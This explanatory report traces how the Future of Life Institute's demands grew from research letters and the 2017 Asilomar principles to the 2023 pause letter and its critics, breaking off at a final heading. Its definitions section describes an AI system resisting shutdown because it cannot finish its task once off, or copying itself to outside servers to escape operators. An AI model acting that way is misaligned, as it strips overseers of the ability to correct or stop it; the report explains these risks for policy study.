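# How the Future of Life Institute's AI policy demands moved from voluntary principles to a ban on superintelligence

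## The Future of Life Institute and the terms of the debate

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). It funds research, runs public campaigns and lobbies governments, but it is best known for its open letters, in which researchers and public figures sign a short request about how AI should develop. These requests have grown much stronger since 2015, when FLI wanted more research on safety. Since October 2025 it has wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions hold. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than any human at nearly all mental work.

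### Founding and first requests

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in May 2014 and launched it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to its *Our history*. They were MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. AI was only one subject at the launch, where Tallinn joined a panel on personal genetics, AI and how scientists can press for safe technological progress. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, England, that Tallinn had also helped to found, announced the event in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). In that notice, FLI gave its mission as "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", through research and other initiatives.

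The Future of Life Institute's first large project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers excluded the press and barred attendees from sharing talks without the speaker's permission. They later published the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The scientific organising committee included research directors from Google and Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had recently bought. Sessions covered the economy, the routes to human-level AI, the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", and law. The organisers framed the law session around how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers", and Google's general counsel was on the panel.

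The open letter followed within days. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and FLI's count later passed 11,000. The letter, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), argues that AI is progressing steadily, that small improvements are now worth large sums and so attract more investment, and that the benefits could be enormous. The signatories recommended "expanded research" to make capable systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask any company or government to stop or limit its activities. DeepMind's founders signed, as did Facebook's AI laboratory head Yann LeCun, the chief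 executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values.

FLI attached a longer list of research topics, which also appeared as a paper. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sorted the technical work by the ways a system can fail. Engineers may build the system incorrectly, or they may correctly build the wrong thing. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible will dump its bag and clean up the same dirt again. An attacker may tamper with the system, or its operators may find a fault once it is running and be unable to correct it. The paper compared spending on this research to home insurance. Homeowners pay a small premium against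 a fire that will probably never happen, and the paper argued that even a "non-negligible" chance of very capable AI likewise justifies a modest research budget. The reasoning holds up well, but only because the budget requested was so small. Halting development would cost far more, so anyone who demands it has to show that disaster is more likely or would be worse. Russell and his co-authors were not arguing for a halt, and they objected to critics who called their agenda "anti-AI".

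CSER (2015) reported on 15 January that Musk, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, would give $10 million for a grants programme managed by FLI, most of it for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Kumar (2015) announced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that in July FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million. (The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the figure as $6.5 million.) Some teams worked on systems that learn what people want by watching them. Others studied how an AI might explain its decisions, or how to keep AI weapons under human control. Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, which needs acceleration first and then steering, but he did not mention braking. Tegmark told Malay Mail (2015)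 that a race was under way between the technology's power and "the growing wisdom with which we manage it". He complained that all the investment so far had gone into making systems more intelligent, and he wanted to fund work on managing them.

About $1.2 million of the grant money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It was pleased with the programme but considered FLI, then run entirely by volunteers, a somewhat risky partner. In 2015 it also listed "counterproductive regulation" among the dangers of drawing attention to the field, though on balance it expected the grants to make such regulation less likely.

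FLI did support one call for a ban that year. On 28 July Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh announced a letter against autonomous weapons, which Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, said FLI had helped to organise. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". It argued that such weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power builds them they will become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. It cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents, and added that AI weapons could provoke a public backlash against the whole field. The ban would have covered one military use of AI and would not have restricted the development of general AI.

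### Five terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it cannot draft a contract. A single system that could do the work of a lawyer, an accountant and a research chemist, and learn a fourth profession on request, would qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses nearly the same definition.

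*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark and Tallinn co-wrote, uses a different standard, that of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, but this unevenness helps explain why two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues call the term "a constantly moving goalpost", and a legislator who wanted to use it would first have to settle on a definition.

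Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Chess programs already have such a lead in one game, and a superintelligence would also have it in law, chemistry, military planning and persuasion. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow companies to sell AGI, a system that equals a good professional at everything.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up development of the next. For example, engineers might use a training method found by one model to train its successor, which then finds a still better method in less time. If the first round took twelve months and every later round took half as long as the one before, even an endless series of rounds would fit into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … months), but nothing guarantees that the time would keep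 halving. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress will accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research, and equally plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow it. Russell and colleagues quoted an expert panel of 2008–09 that was sceptical overall of the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion", but still wanted more research on it. They also noted that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that another system like itself is reliable. A self-improving AI would therefore have trouble proving that its successor is reliable.

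Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or override an AI system, for example because it copied itself to outside servers before its operators could switch it off. Russell and colleagues gave the standard argument for why a system might do this even if nobody built it to resist. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. People can also lose control without the system resisting, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this passive kind in its definition. For example, a government might hand one decision after another to AI until no official knows how to take them back.

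Definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be lasting. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be lasting. A regulator who used the European wording could step in earlier. Experts also disagree about the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. By their analysis, loss of control would require a system to have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability,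 and a setting that gives it the chance.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Real chips idle some of the time, so the true figure would be lower. Compute appeals to policymakers because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, which they can't do with ideas. But a limit on training alone would leave a gap, because developers also improve results by letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers.

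### From a voluntary norm to a permanent ban

The mildest demand a campaign can make is a voluntary norm, a standard of conduct that developers accept and nobody enforces. A company that breaks one loses some reputation and perhaps some staff. AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities, began as voluntary norms. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law.

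A voluntary pause requires more of developers than voluntary principles do, because they must stop something, such as large training runs, for a stated time. Competition makes this difficult. A company that stops alone falls behind those that continue, so each has a reason to wait for the others and to doubt them when they say they have stopped.

Licensing and liability both rely on the state. Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's approval before it builds or releases a system, much as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying is meant to encourage care. It works poorly for the largest harms, since no company can pay damages that exceed its entire worth.

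Under a conditional prohibition, nobody may build a technology until the whole class of systems meets stated conditions. Under licensing, an applicant has to show only that one system is safe enough. Much depends on who decides whether the conditions have been met. If they are impossible to satisfy, or no one has the authority to declare them satisfied, the prohibition is permanent in practice. A permanent ban, like those in the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, has no condition for lifting it.

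The demands are ordered by legal force, which is only part of what makes a demand strong. A voluntary pause could halt every large training run in the world for months, while a licensing law might halt none. Breadth matters too. The weapons letter of July 2015 asked for a permanent ban, the strongest form, but only on a narrow class of machines. Russell and colleagues proposed tests that apply to any of these policies, including whether anyone can verify compliance and enforce the rule, how far it reduces risk, whether it stifles useful technology, and whether governments are likely to adopt it. These tests can conflict, since a broad ban may reduce risk the most but is also the hardest to get adopted and the most likely to stop something useful.

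### Five questions for every document

An open letter's tone can make its demands seem larger or smaller than they are. Five questions help separate the demands from the tone, and the two letters of 2015 show how to apply them. "Binding" here describes the measure the signatories want, since a letter by itself binds no one.

| Question | Research letter, January 2015 | Weapons letter, July 2015 |
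|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | No one by name; in effect, researchers and their funders | No one by name; in effect, governments |
| What must they do? | Expand research on robust and beneficial AI | Ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Is it binding? | No | Yes, once states adopt the ban |
| When does it end? | No end stated | No end stated |
| Who signed? | AI researchers, company founders and research heads, public figures | Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others at the announcement |

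The last question needs the most care, because a signature means more when the signer has to give something up. DeepMind's founders could sign the January 2015 research letter without changing any of their plans.

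## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop and use AI. FLI and its guests drew them up at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. FLI, which had wanted more research two years earlier, now wanted the people who build AI to accept a voluntary norm.

### The conference

Beneficial AI 2017 ran from 5 to 8 January, right after a workshop for FLI-funded researchers. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, listed nearly 160 participants. All three founders of DeepMind came, as did Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu and Tom Gruber of Apple. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, which Amodei later left to run its rival Anthropic. Musk and Tallinn helped pay for the event and spoke at it. Human Rights Watch and the American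 Civil Liberties Union each had a speaker on the policy panel.

The first full day covered jobs and the economy, Saturday afternoon covered superintelligence, and the last day covered law and ethics. One panel on Saturday afternoon discussed the question "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" No session title included the question of whether anyone should build it, but the same panel was also given the question "What would we like to happen?" and could have discussed it there.

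The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, thought the conference's mix of subjects was a clever way to make AI safety respectable. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he joked that sceptics could claim they had come to hear about unemployment and just happened to be nearby when Musk talked about superintelligence. One speaker described a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

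### Drafting by survey

FLI's organisers compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI from published reports on its opportunities and threats. They merged overlapping views into draft principles, surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the drafts, added several principles and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they kept only the principles that at least 90% supported, which left 23.

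Alexander found most of the draft principles "generic platitudes", such as that everybody should benefit from AI, but people still argued about them. His lunch table had a calm discussion led by a Harvard philosophy professor, but Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

It is hard to tell what the principles lost during revision. FLI mentioned the rival versions but did not publish them, and Alexander, following a conference policy against reporting who said what, named no principle that failed. Some qualifiers in the final wording look like compromises, though they may have been in the drafts from the start. Principle 6 requires AI systems to be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible", and principle 13 forbids uses of personal data that "unreasonably" curtail liberty.

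Under the 90% rule, about 16 objectors could have blocked a principle if everyone answered the final survey. Conn's programme lists at least 18 speakers from companies and laboratories that were developing AI, so the developers could have blocked anything they all disliked. A principle that told them to stop or slow down would have had little chance of passing, though neither FLI nor Alexander mentions anyone proposing one.

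### Six principles that bear on the later demands

Most of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern matters such as privacy, transparency in court and shared prosperity. Six of them (5, 18, 19, 21, 22 and 23) touch on FLI's later demands.

Principle 5 is titled "Race Avoidance", but its text is milder: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A company could follow this and still develop AI as fast as possible. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) explained that companies would want to cut corners because the first team to a breakthrough wins money, prestige and market power. Suppose two companies are each six months from releasing the same product, and proper testing takes three months. A company that tests alone releases three months after its rival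 and may lose the market, but if both test, neither falls behind. Cooperation would delay the product only as a side effect, and only until the tests were finished.

Alexander's notes on the conference's discussion of arms races go further than principle 5, which includes neither regulation nor diplomacy. If two teams are close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a large advantage, he wrote, both will probably skip safety testing. He concluded that countries would need regulation at home and cooperation abroad, and he worried that the attendees, mostly Americans and Europeans, had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Principle 5 also presupposes safety standards, but AI research had no formal ones in 2017, as Gizmodo pointed out in its report on the principles.

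Principle 18 says only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", although its title, "AI Arms Race", suggests a rivalry between countries over AI in general. The Future of Life Institute (2017) confirmed the narrow reading that March, in a note explaining that principle 5 dealt with races between companies. A race between governments to build AGI therefore falls under neither principle, unless a government laboratory counts as a "team". Principle 18 is also weaker than the weapons letter of July 2015, which called for a ban. This is the clearest case in the document of wording softened from FLI's earlier request, although it does not prove that anyone at Asilomar struck out a ban. Toby Walsh, who had helped to announce the letter, also signed the principles, and he warned that militaries were already racing to field "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from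 civilians.

Under principle 19, "Capability Caution", people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree on any. The principle leaves open whether superintelligence is possible. If it were impossible, banning it would be pointless. Signatories interpreted the principle very differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as advice to prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the literal text, but told FLI that the principle "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.

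Under principle 21, AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks" (those that could kill vast numbers of people or end humanity's future), "must" receive "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is usually the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, while a one in ten million chance comes to 800. Someone who believed the first figure could use the principle to defend drastic measures, while someone who believed the second could use it to defend a modest research budget. Because the principle gives no probability, people who disagreed completely about the danger could all support it.

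Principle 22, the strictest of the six, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous. Researchers at the preceding workshop had held a panel on whether such self-improvement would be fast, slow or absent. The principle permits anyone to build such a system and does not specify who would choose or check the measures. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, because engineers who use one model to help train the next may be taking part in recursive self-improvement without having designed any single system to improve itself.

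Principle 23 is the only one that names superintelligence. It allows people to develop superintelligence only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not just a single country or organisation. The principle thus permits building superintelligence and restricts only its purpose. It sets no safety condition, though principles 6, 10 and 21 deal with safety. A company could declare that it was working for everyone and consider principle 23 met.

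### Signatures and a resolution

FLI's page lists 5,720 signatures. A later California resolution, reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), divides the same total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, so fewer than a third of the signatories were specialists. An early count in Gizmodo was nearly 2,300, including 880 researchers. Hassabis, Musk, Gruber and Google's Jeff Dean signed, and FLI also claimed the support of research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI. As in 2015, signing required little of them, but they accepted a standard that others could later quote against them.

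California's legislature also endorsed the principles. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution in April 2018 to support them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The Assembly passed it on 25 June, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), and the Senate followed on 30 August by 39 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The measure was a concurrent resolution, by which the two chambers state an opinion. The Future of Life Institute called it "legislation" in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but conceded in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley told Techwire that he wanted to begin a dialogue between legislators and researchers and "to put some of these issues on people's radar".

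A second attempt in 2023 shows how little the endorsement required of legislators. The Assembly passed a nearly identical resolution by 74 votes to none, but the Senate sent it to a committee and it went no further. No organisation, FLI included, had registered support or opposition by the Assembly hearing in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) also lists two bills from that year that would have had legal force, one setting rules for automated decision tools and the other creating a state office for AI. Appropriations committees held both back. The comparison is imperfect because the bills would have cost money and the resolution would not, but legislators who supported the principles unanimously were clearly less ready to turn anything like them into law.

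### Agreement without enforcement

Gizmodo pointed out that nobody was responsible for enforcing or updating the principles, and that developers could violate them and "face no consequences". It doubted that a company would care about global condemnation if its superintelligence brought in unprecedented profits while threatening humanity.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who had attended the conference, replied that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties. His example was the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined the treaty, but he argued that it complied anyway because breaking such a strong norm would have severe political and economic consequences. He added that this had been enough "so far".

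The landmine case supports Lin less than it first appears to. The treaty binds the countries that joined it, and it forbids a specific object, so outsiders can recognise a violation and condemn it. A breach of principle 5 would be much harder to spot. If a company cut its testing from three months to two, outsiders would need to know how much testing was enough and how much the company had done, but the principles set no testing standard and provide for no inspections. Lin saw a related problem with "value alignment", the aim of making AI systems act on human values. He said people at Asilomar talked about it a great deal, but there was "little discussion of what these human values are".

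FLI's defence was that it had never meant the principles as rules. The Future of Life Institute (2017) told newsletter readers it hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Anthony Aguirre welcomed the vagueness of the call for "beneficial intelligence". "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo, so long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. One signatory told FLI that he valued the list as a kind of "meta-analysis" of earlier ones from Stanford, the White House and others, but that it would take work to clarify.

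The story of the postdoc and his professor is better evidence that agreement can matter by itself. Each was interested in AI safety but kept quiet because he did not know that the other was too. A public list of famous signatories solves that problem because researchers can see who else takes the subject seriously, and they know their colleagues can see it too. Alexander thought the conference had done this very successfully for research on AI goals, but "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Weld's case is consistent with that doubt. The principles made it easier to discuss extreme risks in public and gave critics a text to hold companies to, but they could not show that the signatories agreed on how large the risks were or what to do about them.

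The online magazine Mind Matters (2021) made the opposite criticism, calling the principles "a few vague ethical aspirations offered to guide a top-down control regime" and describing some of them as attempts to grab power. This is wrong about the 2017 document, which gives nobody any power. The criticism is stronger as a warning about how others might use the principles, because a government could read almost anything into "strict safety and control measures".

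Biologists had also met at Asilomar, in 1975, to set limits on biotechnology, a parallel that GeekWire drew in January 2017. One of Alexander's readers recalled that the biologists had barred certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and was glad that the AI researchers had only exchanged ideas. The 2017 principles did not follow this precedent of scientists agreeing to stop some of their own work.

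### What the later demands took from 2017

The aims behind several of FLI's later demands already appear in the 2017 principles. Principle 5 treats competition as a danger to safety, and principle 23 rejects superintelligence built for a single state, which is close to FLI's later case against a national race for AGI. Principle 16 says humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, which anticipates the later emphasis on human control. Principle 22 has the most direct successor in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026, which also pairs self-improvement with self-replication but forbids AI systems designed to do either on their own.

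The principles included almost no means of achieving their aims. None contained a pause, a compute cap, a licence or liability for harm, and governments appeared mainly in principle 3, as partners in a "constructive and healthy exchange" with researchers. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. The 2017 principles required superintelligence to serve "widely shared" ideals but did not require anyone to find out whether the public wanted it, whereas FLI's 2025 statement made strong public support a condition for lifting a ban. Most importantly, principle 23 allowed developers to build superintelligence if their purpose was good enough. The 2025 statement would forbid building it for any purpose until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

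## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI asked every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and published it on 28 March. It was the first time FLI had asked AI companies to stop part of their main business.

### The text

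In the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quoted the twentieth of its own 2017 principles, that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". It complained that this was not happening and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". FLI did not quote the fifth principle, that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but its complaint about the race implies that the laboratories had broken it.

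The signatories then set a rule that the 2017 principles lacked, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. In support, they cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast their compute grew. The signatories responded, "We agree. That point is now."

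The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, and not to resume for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all key actors. It would be voluntary, but if developers could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

The letter asked developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard of proof, and it is very hard to meet for technology whose behavior its makers cannot predict. In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent, but its example was the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles rule out only "unreasonable"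 safety risks, which is a much weaker test, because a regulator can find a car's risks reasonable while knowing that some of the cars will kill people.

FLI did not initially say what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. On 12 April, its paper for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), described the request as asking developers to pause "until they have protocols in place to ensure that their systems are safe". On that reading, six months was the minimum, and the pause would end when developers met that condition. Since 2025, FLI has also called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until conditions are met, though the conditions are different and governments would enforce the ban.

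The letter said it was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general", and that researchers should continue making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. Meanwhile, developers should help policymakers create seven measures, including a regulator, an auditing system and liability for harm.

FLI cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics as precedents for stopping. It later added the biologists' 1975 Asilomar conference. That comparison has a weakness, because the biologists had halted their own experiments, while most signers of the pause letter were asking other people to stop.

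### What FLI meant by it

Three days after publishing the letter, FLI explained how it was drafted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI staff wrote it after consulting Stuart Russell, the heads of several AI nonprofits, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

FLI accepted that "more powerful than GPT-4" needed a definition and suggested using compute. It wrote that most researchers considered the total calculation in a training run "a good proxy" for a system's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It did not propose a number, and choosing one would have been awkward. OpenAI had refused to publish GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*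 pointed out. FLI's April paper relied on an estimate by the research group Epoch, which put GPT-4's training compute at about eight times that of the next largest model, Google's Minerva. If the threshold had been GPT-4's level, Google could have used seven times Minerva's compute in its next training run and still complied.

The pause would therefore have affected what FLI called a "very small pool of actors". It would not have applied to products already on the market or to most research. FLI hoped the leading companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, though it did not expect six months to be enough for the reforms it wanted.

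FLI also believed that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause" and kept going because their rivals did. Its evidence was that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation. But a company can want regulation without wanting to stop, and may even want it so that it can continue. If FLI was right, a joint public promise would have solved the problem, since a company willing to stop alongside its competitors loses little by promising to do so.

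Akhil (2023) was more doubtful in the same day's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, recalling the Manhattan Project scientists who petitioned in 1945 against dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities and asking readers how likely AI laboratories were to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure.

### Who signed

Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800, while FLI's newsletter claimed over 30,000. The counts most likely differed because people signed faster than FLI could check their names. FLI's copy of the letter from 5 May has 27,565 signatures, so FLI may have removed some during vetting. Its web page later showed 31,810.

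Someone shared the letter on social media before its official release, and pranksters added false names. According to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, these included OpenAI's Sam Altman, China's president Xi Jinping and Meta's Yann LeCun. Gorrell, writing for Pirate Wires, also found the names of Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Anthony Aguirre told him that FLI had removed the Altman and Gates signatures and tightened its checks, but Altman's name then appeared again. FLI stopped displaying new names until it could catch up.

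Besides Bengio and Russell, the genuine signatories still included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari, economist Daron Acemoglu and physicist John Hopfield. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed too, which matters because so few Chinese researchers had been at Asilomar. Three DeepMind scientists also signed, including FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2017 principles, did not sign, and VICE found no signatories from OpenAI.

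Some signatories had doubts about the letter. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, tweeted that he didn't think "a six month pause is the best idea". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect "but the spirit is right". The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how many people were worried than of how many wanted this particular pause. Most signatories were also not training anything larger than GPT-4, so the pause would not have applied to them.

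### Objections and replies

FLI cited a dozen pieces of research for its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Four of the researchers it cited objected. The first piece cited, known as "Stochastic Parrots", was a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products produce.

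Max Tegmark told Reuters that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This doesn't answer Emily Bender's objection, because the sentence is about human-competitive intelligence and she said her paper had never been about "too powerful AI". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI also cited, made a similar complaint. Her research argued that present-day AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human level. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, was also cited and stood by the letter.

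FLI replied more broadly that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. Gebru and colleagues overstated their criticism when they wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", since it raised the risks of propaganda and job losses and asked for watermarking, which they also supported. They had a better case on their main demand, because even the longer paper that FLI published in April contained no rule requiring developers to disclose their training data.

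Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the letter's exaggerations to make companies lock down their models, making it harder for outsiders to fix real security problems. In May FLI did ask governments to prohibit open-source publication of the most powerful systems unless they met especially strict requirements. By July the dispute had produced another open letter. Taylor (2023) reported that more than 1,370 business founders, chief executives and academics had signed it, rejecting the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity.

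Eliezer Yudkowsky had signed FLI's research letter in 2015 but refused to sign this one because it was "asking for too little". In TIME he argued that AI had taken more than 60 years to get this far, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He believed researchers would have to succeed at the first serious attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs that applied to militaries as well as companies. He said governments should track every GPU (the type of chip used to train AI) and be willing to bomb an illegal data centre, even if that risked war with a nuclear power. He later added that he did not expect anyone to adopt this.

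Bengio had already conceded at the launch that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He wanted time to build institutions that could deal with the risks afterwards, whereas Yudkowsky thought the world needed time to solve a scientific problem. If Yudkowsky was right, a six-month pause would only delay the disaster.

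Yudkowsky also proposed a limit on training compute that governments would lower over the years, which would have fixed a weakness in FLI's threshold. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay under an unchanged limit and still build a system that would once have needed eight times as much compute.

At an MIT event on 13 April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said FLI had claimed in an earlier version that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it was not and "won't for some time". He added that the letter entirely omitted other work OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues. Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, also found it unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Both were right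 that the letter lacked detail, but OpenAI was keeping secret the figure FLI would have needed to provide it.

Others feared that a pause would let rivals catch up. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system they cannot control. The first answer works only if the pause ends on time. A pause that lasted until developers could prove their systems safe might have run for years, giving rivals who ignored it time to catch up.

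AI companies also had competitors at home. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and gave other companies, some of which employed signatories, time to improve their own products. Tegmark found this "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in the drafting. His answer is fair about motives, but Epoch's estimate suggests that the critics were right about the effect, since no company except OpenAI was close to the threshold. By July, Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI.

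### No laboratory paused

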